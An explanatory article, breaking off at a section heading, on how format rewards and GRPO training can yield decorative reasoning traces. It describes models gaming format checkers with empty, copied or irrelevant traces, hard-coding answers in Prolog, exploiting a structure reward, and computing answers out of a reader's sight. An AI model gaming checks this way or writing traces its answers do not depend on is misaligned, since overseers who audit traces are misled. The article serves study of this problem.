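# Format rewards and decorative reasoning traces: what rewarding form guarantees, and what constrained decoding guarantees instead

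## Reasoning traces, required formats and the problem of decoration

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its final answer and presents as its reasoning. Many developers train models to write the trace in a fixed format by rewarding both correct answers and output that follows the format. A model can earn both rewards with a trace that plays little or no part in producing the answer. Such a trace is decorative, and it will mislead anyone who reads it to learn how the model reached its answer.

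### How a model writes a trace

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a large language model as a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. As *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) explains, the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The software adds this token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Because each draw involves chance, the same question can lead to a different output every time.

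The model generates the trace and then the answer in this same loop, one token at a time. When it starts the answer, its input contains both the question and the whole trace. If the first line of a calculation contains a product, the model can use that product in the second line. But the procedure does not require the model to take its answer from the trace, and it could still answer from the question directly.

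The most common name for this text is "chain of thought". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace" because the words suggest the steps a person might take, and they propose the neutral term "derivational trace". They also distinguish the trace from the summaries that some products display. OpenAI's o1, for instance, hides its trace and sometimes shows users a cleaned-up account of it.

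### Training on answers

Developers train models to produce traces largely through reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with test cases. In each round of training, the model first answers the same question several times. Each complete output, including both the trace and the answer, is one rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, reports 16 rollouts per question.

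A program then scores the rollouts. In the simplest case, it finds the final answer in each one, compares it with the known answer, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is the answer reward, the part of the reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

Last comes reinforcement: the training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less. DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against the others for the same question. The comparison yields a number called the advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces the rollout:

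advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 rollouts end in the right answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 15 of the 16 were right, each correct rollout would have an advantage of only about +0.26.

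The algorithm assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout. When a right answer raises that advantage, the algorithm also makes the preceding trace more probable, whether or not the trace contributed to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) call this kind of reward outcome-based in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out that DeepSeek's training procedure therefore treats an incorrect trace that precedes a correct answer exactly like a correct trace.

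### Why developers require a format

The scoring program has to find the answer before it can compare it, and an answer in the middle of a paragraph is hard to find reliably. DeepSeek-AI therefore asked for the final answer to math problems in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. A format also separates the reasoning from the answer, so developers can study the reasoning and show users the answer. If the format is strict enough, a person or a program can go through the steps one by one.

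A small problem is enough to compare formats. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many are left?

DeepSeek-AI prompts the model to put its reasoning between "think" tags and its answer between "answer" tags. A tag is a label in angle brackets that marks where a section starts or stops. For the baker's rolls, the think section might hold "6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33" and the answer section "33". The tags don't limit what the model writes between them.

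A JSON schema asks for more. JSON is a common notation for data in labelled fields, and a schema lists the fields that an output must have. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes a schema for a mathematics tutor, with a list of steps and a separate field for the final answer. An output in that form could look like this:

```
{
  "steps": [
    {"explanation": "Count the rolls baked", "output": "6 * 8 = 48"},
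    {"explanation": "Take away the rolls sold", "output": "48 - 15 = 33"}
  ],
  "final_answer": "33"
}
```

When the steps are in separate fields, an application can display them one at a time and let a pupil move through the solution at their own pace. OpenAI's *Introduction to Structured Outputs* describes this use. OpenAI also advises developers that a separate field for reasoning can improve the final answer.

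The strictest of these formats is a program. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a small model to write Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the software derives what follows from them. A program for the baker's rolls, on the pattern of theirs, has only a few lines:

```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
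trays(6).
rolls_per_tray(8).
sold(15).
solve(Left) :-
    trays(T), rolls_per_tray(R), sold(S),
    { Baked = T * R },
    { Left = Baked - S }.
```

The first line loads an arithmetic library. Three facts then record the numbers in the problem, and the rule named "solve" looks them up and does the calculation inside the curly braces. When Prolog runs the program, it returns 33. An auditor can check each fact against the wording of the question, and anyone can rerun the derivation because it follows fixed rules. Mellgren and colleagues have in mind uses in health care and law, where someone must be able to justify a decision later.

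Strict formats are also useful in training. *GlobalRAG* (2025), which trains models on questions that take several searches to answer, requires a trace that a program can parse, so that developers can reward the plan and the individual steps as well as the final answer.

### Well-formed, valid, causally used

A trace is well-formed if it passes the format checker, whatever its content. Some checkers only look for tags, while others test whether a JSON object has the required fields or whether a program parses.

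A trace is valid if its steps are correct both under the rules of its notation and for the problem at hand. "15 − 6 = 9" is correct arithmetic but irrelevant to how many rolls the baker has left. Similarly, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a database query can follow the grammar of the query language SQL and still be the wrong query. Some training methods score the two properties separately. *VeriLogic* (2026), which trains models on logical reasoning, uses one check for the structure of a response and another for the correctness of its proofs.

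A trace is causally used if its content affects the answer, so that changing or cutting the trace changes the answer. Reading the trace can't establish this; someone has to alter it and see how the model then answers. The table gives invented cases in which an experimenter rewrites the trace with different numbers before the model answers. In every case, the trace is correctly placed between its tags.

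| Original trace | Original answer | Rewritten trace | New answer | Properties of the original trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33 | 33 | 6 × 8 = 50, 50 − 15 = 35 | 35 | well-formed, valid, causally used |
| 15 − 6 = 9, 9 + 8 = 17 | 33 | 15 − 6 = 12, 12 + 8 = 20 | 33 | well-formed only |
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33 | 33 | 6 × 8 = 50, 50 − 15 = 35 | 33 | well-formed and valid, but unused |

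Two models can write the same correct calculation in their reasoning traces even if only one of them takes its answer from the trace. A format checker would pass both traces, and so would a teacher who marks every step, because the texts are identical.

A model can also rely on an invalid trace. If it writes "6 × 8 = 46, 46 − 15 = 31" and answers 31, it may well have used the trace, even though the multiplication is wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a similar pair of mismatches, but instead of validity they consider whether the trace is explicit enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. A trace can be easy to check but have no causal link to the answer, or the answer can depend heavily on a trace that is too vague to check.

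A decorative trace is a well-formed trace whose content, valid or invalid, has little or no effect on the answer. The word comes from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to single steps. The paper calls a step "true-thinking" if it affects the model's prediction and "decorative-thinking" if it barely does, so one trace can contain both. Even a correct self-check, where the model appears to review its own work, is decorative if it has no effect on the answer.

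How much this matters depends on what the trace is for. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if performance is the goal, there is no need to assume that traces mean to the model what they seem to mean to a reader. For someone who only wants the number of rolls, a decorative trace wastes only the compute used to generate it. It matters more to an auditor, or to a developer who reads traces to catch unsafe behaviour, because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, inspecting a step with no causal effect can give a misleading view of the model's computation.

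The answer reward gives only limited protection against decorative traces. *GlobalRAG* describes its exact-match answer reward as preventing credit on "well-formed but unfaithful traces", but the reward withholds credit only when the answer is wrong. A model that wrote "15 − 6 = 9, 9 + 8 = 17" between the right tags and then gave the correct answer, 33, would receive the full answer reward and the format reward.

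### Where the answer may come from instead

If the trace does not produce the answer, the model must compute it somewhere else. It may do so before the trace begins, because it processes the whole question before generating the first token, and that may be enough for a calculation as easy as 6 × 8 − 15. The trace is then at best a write-up of a result the model has already computed. Yu and colleagues draw this conclusion when cutting the trace short leaves the model's probabilities for the answer essentially unchanged.

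The working may also sit in free text beside the formal part. The format that Mellgren and colleagues used has a section of ordinary prose ahead of the Prolog program. A model can do the multiplication and the subtraction there, and then write a program with a single working line:

```
solve(Left) :- Left = 33.
```

Prolog runs this program without error and returns 33. Hard-coding means writing the finished answer into a program as a constant instead of having the program compute it. In such a case, the prose may well help produce the answer, but the program is decorative, which is awkward because the program is the part developers wanted to audit.

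Finally, the network may compute the answer internally while writing the trace's tokens. Each token takes another pass through the network, and in a transformer (the design behind most current language models) a pass can draw on internal values from earlier passes as well as the words they produced. So the network could in principle work towards 33 while the visible words concern something else. Kambhampati and colleagues offer the related speculation that intermediate tokens may act as a scaffold that helps the model fit itself to solutions. Internal computation of this kind is harder to detect than the other cases because deleting the trace also removes the extra passes, which may change the answer even though rewriting the trace would not. A test that only deletes text could therefore make a decorative trace look causally used.

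### Two ways of enforcing the form

During training, developers can use a program to check each rollout against the required schema or syntax, then add a format reward based only on that check to the answer reward. DeepSeek-AI gave the two rewards equal weight. This training makes well-formed output more likely but does not guarantee it.

A grammar can instead enforce the form while the model generates text. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines grammar-constrained decoding as blocking, at each step, every token that could not lead to an output the grammar allows. A finished output is then certain to parse, but its content can still be wrong. OpenAI cautions that this is true of its own schemas, giving the example of a mistaken step in a mathematical solution.

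## What a format reward checks and how it is combined with the answer reward

Format checkers range from a simple search for tags to a full compiler. All the common kinds accept some outputs that contain no reasoning.

### What the checkers accept

If the developers want the reasoning between think tags, the simplest checker searches the output for the opening and closing tags and accepts the output if it finds both. For the question about the baker's rolls, a model could pass by leaving the think section empty and writing "33" as its answer. It could also pass by filling the section with "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 15 rolls", which only restates the question. If the checker only counts tags, it will also accept a closing tag that comes before the opening one.

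A model can also fill the reasoning section by copying text from the prompt. The prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the format with placeholders, with "reasoning process here" between the think tags and "answer here" between the answer tags. A model that copied the first placeholder and replaced the second with "33" would satisfy a tag checker.

Developers can check the order of the parts with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a whole string of text. The pattern might require an opening think tag, any text, a closing think tag and then an answer section, with nothing before or after. This rules out misplaced tags and calculations outside the sections. But developers usually write "any text" as `.*`, which also matches no text at all. The variant `.+` requires at least one character, which can be a single space. A minimum length would stop blank traces, though a model could reach it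 by repeating the question. A regular expression can also reject a sound calculation just because it runs over two lines, since in many programming languages the dot does not match a line break unless the programmer asks for it.

For a schema like OpenAI's for the mathematics tutor, a schema validator confirms that the output has a list of steps and a final answer, and that each step consists of an explanation and a result. A list can be empty, so a schema with only those requirements accepts this:

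```
{"steps": [], "final_answer": "33"}
```

Schema languages let a developer set a minimum number of steps and a minimum length for each explanation. A model could meet both minimums with one step whose explanation is "Solve the problem" and whose result is "33".

When the trace is a program, a parser tests whether it follows the language's grammar, and a compiler also catches some other errors, such as using an undefined variable. Neither checks whether the program computes anything. An empty file is a valid Python program, and so is a file of comments that repeat the question. If the scoring program also ran the code and looked for a result, both files would fail, but a single line that prints 33 would still pass. A compiler can also be used for the answer reward, as DeepSeek-AI describes for competition programming, where it runs the model's code against test cases, but there the code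 is the answer and not the trace.

DeepSeek-AI limited its requirements to structure so that it could observe how the model's reasoning developed without steering the content. It also decided against scoring the reasoning with a neural network, because it had seen models exploit such scorers during large-scale training. A checker that ignores content cannot push the model towards a particular style of reasoning, but it will also accept an output that contains no reasoning.

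### Four ways of combining the rewards

In the formulas below, A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is 1 for a well-formed output and 0 for a malformed one. The plainest scheme adds them. DeepSeek-AI used it for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples:

R = A + F

Other developers give the answer more weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, trained models to answer questions about images. Their prompt asks for reasoning between think tags and a final answer in a box, and their reward counts the answer nine times as heavily as the form:

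R = 0.9A + 0.1F

A third scheme makes the answer reward conditional on the format. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, trained a judge, a model that compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The judge has to work in two turns. In the first it selects a few criteria from a list of nine and notes possible flaws in the responses, and in the second it goes back over the responses with those flaws in mind and gives its verdict. With the constants that Jiao and colleagues chose, the reward is:

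R = −100 if the output is malformed
R = −10 if it is well-formed and the verdict is wrong
R = 0 if it is well-formed and the verdict is right

The table applies the three formulas to four possible outputs. It assumes that the scoring program can find the answer even in a malformed output.

| Output | A + F | 0.9A + 0.1F | Penalty, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and well-formed | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
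| Wrong and well-formed | 1 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Right and malformed | 1 | 0.9 | −100 |
| Wrong and malformed | 0 | 0 | −100 |

GRPO compares rollouts for the same question, so the differences between the rows matter more than the totals. Under the equal sum, a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a right answer in the wrong format. The 0.9/0.1 weighting clearly favours the right answer. The penalty favours the correctly formatted wrong answer instead, and a malformed output earns the same reward whether its answer is right or wrong. Jiao and colleagues intended this because they wanted the model to learn the format first.

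All three formulas give "33" the same top score whether it follows a copied placeholder or a full calculation. This loophole is large for the judge because it chooses between only two responses. If it guessed, it would be right about half the time, so about half of its well-formed but empty traces would earn the maximum.

The format check was still useful, because when Jiao and colleagues removed it, the model learned to skip the reasoning and write only the verdict. They also trained a version whose second turn used a generic instruction to re-evaluate the responses, without the criteria and flaws from the first turn. Its accuracy was up to 2.8 points lower. This suggests that the content of the first turn helped the judge on average, but it does not show that any particular verdict depended on that content. A format reward can thus keep a trace in the output, and the trace may be useful,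 but the reward depends only on whether the trace is present.

### A loss on the delimiters alone

The fourth scheme has no column in the table because it does not score the model's own answer as right or wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, wanted to train reasoning on questions whose answers no program can check, such as open-ended ones. They mark the start and the end of the trace with one special token each, and they train the model to produce those two tokens by minimising a separate quantity, the format loss:

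L = −log p(start) − log p(end)

Here p(start) is the probability that the model opens a trace directly after the question, and p(end) is the probability that it closes the trace after the text it has written. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. Training reduces the loss by raising these two probabilities, and the loss contains no term for the words in between. If a trace reaches the maximum length without an end token, the software adds one, so every trace is complete before the model trains on it. Wang and colleagues chose this mild penalty because they did not want to punish exploration harshly. By contrast, the judge's training penalizes one missing element ten times as much as a wrong verdict.

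In place of the answer reward, Wang and colleagues measure how probable the reference answer becomes once the model has written its trace. They subtract the score for an empty trace and count any negative result as zero. Suppose the reference answer, "33", is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 with no trace. A full calculation that raises the probability to 0.9 scores 0.3. A trace that only restates the question and leaves the probability at 0.6 scores zero, as does an empty trace. Like the other format rewards, the format loss doesn't measure content, but the score used with it does distinguish a helpful trace from a useless one.

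### When the answer reward also requires the format

The table's assumption that a malformed output still has a readable answer is often wrong. Liu and colleagues compute A from the answer in the box, and F also requires the box. If a model gives the right answer in a box but omits the think tags, it loses only the format term and scores 0.9. If it includes the tags but omits the box, the program finds no answer and both terms are 0, so the model loses the whole reward for a right answer even though the format term is only a tenth of it.

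DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward has a similar overlap. Its format term checks the think tags, but on mathematics problems the answer term also checks form, because it requires the final answer in a specified format, such as a box. A right answer outside the box, after a properly tagged trace, would score 0 for the answer and 1 for format, the same total as a wrong answer after a properly tagged trace.

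An answer reward of this kind measures both whether the model found the answer and whether it wrote the answer where the program looks for it, so it would still reward correct placement if the format reward were removed. Many of the benchmarks on which developers test their models also measure both, so a model can score higher on them just by learning to format its answers.

### A control with only a format reward

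Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, measured how much a format reward alone can raise benchmark scores. Their own method trains a model without known answers. It rewards the model for confidence, meaning that its next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few candidates. The method raised scores on several benchmarks, but the models might only have learned to put their answers in the box. As a control, the researchers trained the same models with only a format reward, which was 1 if the response followed the required format and 0 if it did not, whatever the answer.

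They used six models and five benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH500, AMC and AIME have competition problems, and GPQA has doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Except on GSM8K, they trained and tested on the same questions. This is less of a problem than usual, because neither reward reveals the correct answers. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent before training, after training with the format reward, and after training with the confidence reward.

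| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 39.3 / 49.2 | 14.7 / 15.0 / 16.8 | 4.9 / 5.1 / 6.8 | 0.2 / 1.5 / 3.3 | 17.9 / 24.0 / 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7 / 86.6 / 85.9 | 49.6 / 53.3 / 54.8 | 22.1 / 26.5 / 33.9 | 6.1 / 8.6 / 8.2 | 20.6 / 28.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.5 / 75.4 / 74.8 | 54.8 / 55.8 / 59.7 | 25.1 / 25.9 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 5.4 / 7.2 | 24.7 / 27.1 / 26.7 |
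| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.2 / 85.7 / 86.3 | 74.4 / 75.6 / 81.0 | 45.2 / 49.0 / 50.4 | 9.2 / 11.7 / 14.5 | 24.4 / 27.6 / 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6 / 91.3 / 91.1 | 76.2 / 77.4 / 82.3 | 42.3 / 45.8 / 51.8 | 11.0 / 15.6 / 27.0 | 31.1 / 33.8 / 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.6 / 95.7 / 96.7 | 83.4 / 87.3 / 88.2 | 49.5 / 56.0 / 59.1 | 14.3 / 15.4 / 16.7 | 22.5 / 34.0 / 40.0 |

The format reward raised accuracy in all 30 cases, by 2.8 points on average. The confidence reward raised it by 5.7 points on average and beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 cases. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that their method does more than teach formatting, and the table supports them. But the format reward, which does not depend on what the answer is, still produced about half the average gain of the confidence reward.

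The format reward had its largest effect on GPQA, adding 5.6 points on average and 11.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%, yet five of the six models started below that. Most likely, the scoring program could not parse some of their answers and counted them as wrong. After training with the format reward, four of those five models scored above 25%.

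Formatting may not account for the whole effect. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that was randomly 0 or 1, and the model scored 91.0, 77.4, 45.9, 15.6 and 34.2% on the five benchmarks, each within half a point of the format-reward result. Either random rewards also improved the model's formatting, or the format reward helped for a reason unrelated to format, such as a side effect of reinforcement learning in general. This comparison can't distinguish the two explanations for this model. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that under random rewards, the updates from correct outputs add up while those from incorrect outputs partly cancel.

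According to the paper's text, the two Math models often failed to follow instructions and started at or near zero, but its table lists starting scores for them as high as 95.6%. If the text is right, formatting could explain far more of their improvement than the table's scores would imply. Without those two models, the format reward still accounts for about 43% of the average gain from the confidence reward.

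An accuracy gain of two or three points after training with a format reward is weak evidence of better reasoning, and we can learn little about the traces from its size. Prabhudesai and colleagues present two sample solutions as a sign that the model had learned to reason, but even a correct trace can be decorative.

### Rewarding the structure of an argument

Since syntax is easy to satisfy, developers have tried rewarding other properties of the trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek-AI added a language reward when training DeepSeek-R1, equal to the share of the trace's words in the target language. The traces became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. A trace that only repeated an English question word for word would earn the full language reward if the target language were English.

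A more ambitious attempt comes from Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*. They built a reward on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data support a claim by way of a warrant, the reason why the data bear on the claim. Toulmin's scheme also has a place for backing (support for the warrant), qualifiers and rebuttals. Kim and Yang added two labels from psychology, one for checking one's own progress and one for judging the quality of the reasoning. A small neural network assigns these labels to each sentence of the trace, and a fixed formula turns the labels into a score between 0 and 1:

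structure reward = 0.7 × validity + 0.3 × coherence

Validity is the average of the sentence scores. A sentence scores 1 if its labels form an approved combination, such as a claim alone, and less if they only overlap with one. A claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, and a sentence that only checks progress scores 0. Coherence depends on the order of the labels and equals ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) ÷ all transitions + 1). A step from data to a claim is a good transition, and a step from self-checking to a qualifier is a bad one.

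One possible trace is "The baker sold 15 rolls. So 33 rolls are left." If the network labels the first sentence as data and the second as a claim, validity and coherence are both 1, and the trace receives the maximum without mentioning the trays. "Flour comes from wheat. So bread contains wheat" would receive the same, although it has nothing to do with the question.

Kim and Yang saw models exploit both weaknesses in preliminary runs, which they describe without figures. When they rewarded structure alone, the traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. They then added a reward for length, and the model wrote longer arguments that were well structured but irrelevant to the facts. These patterns subsided only when they added an answer reward.

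The network that assigns the labels is also a weak point. Kim and Yang compared its labels with those of three researchers on 400 sentences, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement. The score averaged 0.67 across all labels and was lowest, at 0.55, for warrants, the sentences that are supposed to connect the evidence to the conclusion.

With all three rewards in place, the method did improve accuracy. The combined reward was 2A plus the structure reward plus a length reward that approaches 1 as the trace grows. Kim and Yang applied it to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on GSM8K and testing on that benchmark and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

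| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Answer and length rewards | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Answer, length and structure rewards | 84.69% | 59.90% |

Both trained models had the same incentive to write a readable answer, so formatting is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 7 points on GSM8K. Rewarding structure can evidently help a model find answers, but the formula has no term for whether the argument is true or whether the answer depends on it. Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score highly. The answer reward makes up for this only on questions that the model cannot solve without a relevant trace.

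## How training can preserve the form while the reasoning loses its role

In GRPO, an answer reward and a format reward affect the network only through each rollout's advantage. A few small groups of rollouts are enough to work out which traces get a higher advantage and which get the same one.

### The advantage with two rewards

Let λ be the weight of the format reward. Each rollout earns

r = answer reward + λ × format reward

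and GRPO turns this into

A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from any point in an unfinished output. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces this network with the group's mean reward. Without an estimate of how well a rollout is going partway through, GRPO gives every token in that rollout the same advantage.

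The examples below use groups of eight rollouts, and both rewards are either 1 or 0.

Suppose all eight rollouts are well-formed and four have the right answer. The right ones get a reward of 1 + λ, the wrong ones get λ, and the mean is 0.5 + λ. Subtracting the mean removes λ, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as without a format reward. Once a model reliably writes the format, the format reward has no further effect on training, whatever its weight.

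The format reward takes effect again if a rollout is malformed. If all eight answers are right but one rollout is malformed, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) explains why a rare failure is penalized so heavily. When a share p of the group succeeds at the only thing that varies, a success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), whose size grows without limit as p approaches 1. This makes it hard for the model to lose a format it has learned.

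**Every answer is wrong.** Suppose six of the eight rollouts are well-formed. These earn λ and the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75λ and the standard deviation is 0.433λ:

well-formed: (λ − 0.75λ) ÷ 0.433λ = +0.58
malformed: (0 − 0.75λ) ÷ 0.433λ = −1.73

The weight cancels, so the advantages are the same for λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. Even at the smaller weight, the format reward alone determines the advantages on this question. The push towards the format is as strong as the push towards the right answer in a group where six of eight answers are right. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the general point that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even very small differences in reward to values of order one.

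These figures can change slightly with the software. Some programs compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which gives +0.54 and −1.62. Many also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a weight as small as that constant would no longer cancel completely.

Without a format reward, all eight rewards in this group would be 0, so all the advantages would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. The format reward makes the update raise the probability of every token in the six well-formed rollouts, including the faulty reasoning and the wrong answers. It therefore has the most influence on questions that are too hard for the model.

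The weight does matter when answers and formats both vary. Take a group with three rollouts that are right and well-formed, one that is right but malformed, and four that are wrong but well-formed. With λ = 1, the right but malformed rollout gets an advantage of −0.77, the same as the wrong ones. With λ = 0.1, it gets +0.84. *GDEPO* (2026) includes a proof that a correct rollout can receive a negative advantage when developers add other rewards to the answer reward.

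Suppose all eight rollouts for the baker's rolls are well-formed and only two give the right answer, 33. One of these has the trace "6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33", and the other has "15 − 6 = 9, 9 + 8 = 17". Both earn a reward of 1 + λ and get an advantage of +1.73, whatever the value of λ. Since the advantage applies to every token, the update reinforces "9 + 8 = 17" as strongly as "48 − 15 = 33".

### Changing the division

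Two proposed changes to GRPO restore the effect of λ when every answer is wrong. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. They removed the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, but removing it also changes the advantages in the all-wrong group to +0.25λ and −0.75λ.

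A team at NVIDIA kept the division but moved it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward separately within the group and apply the weights afterwards:

A = A(answer) + λ × A(format)

In the all-wrong group, every answer gets the same reward, so the answer part is 0. The format part is +0.58 for well-formed rollouts and −1.73 for malformed ones, and the weight then scales both values.

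| Method | Advantages with λ = 1 | Advantages with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.58 and −1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.25 and −0.75 | +0.025 and −0.075 |
| GDPO | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.058 and −0.173 |

In a step the table omits, GDPO normalizes the advantages again across the batch (all the questions in one round of training). This keeps the proportions between questions, so a group that differs only in form still counts for less when λ is small. But if every group in the batch differed only in form, this step would cancel λ again.

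A format reward can also interfere with a third method, DAPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes DAPO as discarding groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. If the software computes the standard deviation from the total reward, a format reward can keep a group of eight wrong answers that DAPO would otherwise discard.

The NVIDIA team tested its method on tool calling, where a model has to choose a function and fill in its parameters. The model had to put its reasoning in think tags and its tool calls and response in other tags. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The figures below are averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

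| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model became much more accurate but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA attributed this to unstable training. Based on the arithmetic, another possible reason is that reward differences stayed small in groups whose responses differed only in form, while differences in correctness could change the reward by up to six times as much.

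*Nautile-370M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes the opposite case, in which format improved with little gain in accuracy. The developers ran 1,200 steps of Dr. GRPO to make the output more uniform, with a larger model as the judge. The responses became cleaner and more consistent, but accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 0.98 points.

Even when λ works as intended, a small weight may not be enough to stop an easy reward from dominating a hard one. The NVIDIA researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was right worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on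 AIME from 53.1 to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3%.

A developer could likewise give a format reward only for right answers. The all-wrong group would then have no effect on training, so the model could not learn the format from questions it never solves. A weak model might therefore take a long time to learn it. The two right answers to the baker's question would still receive the same reward, as they do under Dr. GRPO and GDPO.

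### When the reward favours reasoning

A reasoned trace and a decorative one earn the same when both lead to the right answer, but they may not do so equally often. Suppose that all the traces for a question are well-formed, and that the model writes a reasoned trace with probability q and a decorative one otherwise. Let P be the chance of a right answer after a reasoned trace and D the chance after a decorative one. The overall chance of success is s = qP + (1 − q)D, and in a large group the average advantages are:

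reasoned: (1 − q)(P − D) ÷ √(s(1 − s))
decorative: −q(P − D) ÷ √(s(1 − s))

Every rollout earns the format reward, so the weight λ does not appear. The direction of the push depends only on P − D, so training favours reasoning only to the extent that it makes right answers more likely. The examples below assume that half of the traces are reasoned.

| Kind of question | P | D | Average advantage of a reasoned trace |
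|---|---|---|---|
| Hard without working | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.61 |
| Easy without working | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Written working introduces slips | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.09 |

On a trivial question, the model loses no reward by writing a decorative trace, one that its answer does not depend on. If working through the steps in writing leads to mistakes that the network would not otherwise make, training even favours decorative traces.

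*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) expresses a similar idea in bits of information. If the model's chance of succeeding from some point in its output is p, the rest of the output must supply −log₂ p bits, and training gives more credit to strategies that supply more information per token. If the model would answer a question correctly 5% of the time, the trace has 4.3 bits to supply. At 95%, it has only 0.07 bits to supply, regardless of its length.

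This is why reinforcement learning can teach models to reason on difficult problems even though it scores only the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the central principle of such training is to find and reinforce logically rigorous traces, but it acknowledges that untrained models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete ones. By the formulas above, the argument holds only for questions on which rigorous traces succeed more often than faulty ones. This is not true of every task, since Yu and colleagues found that models could solve many of the puzzles in the ReasoningGym collection without any trace.

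The reward also favours text that helps the network but means nothing to a reader. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model had to multiply two four-digit numbers after writing a string of filler tokens, and the reward depended only on the product. The model still learned to choose useful filler, because some choices made the right product more likely. A high P − D is therefore a reason to expect that the trace affects the answer, but not that anyone can follow it.

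### What breaks a tie

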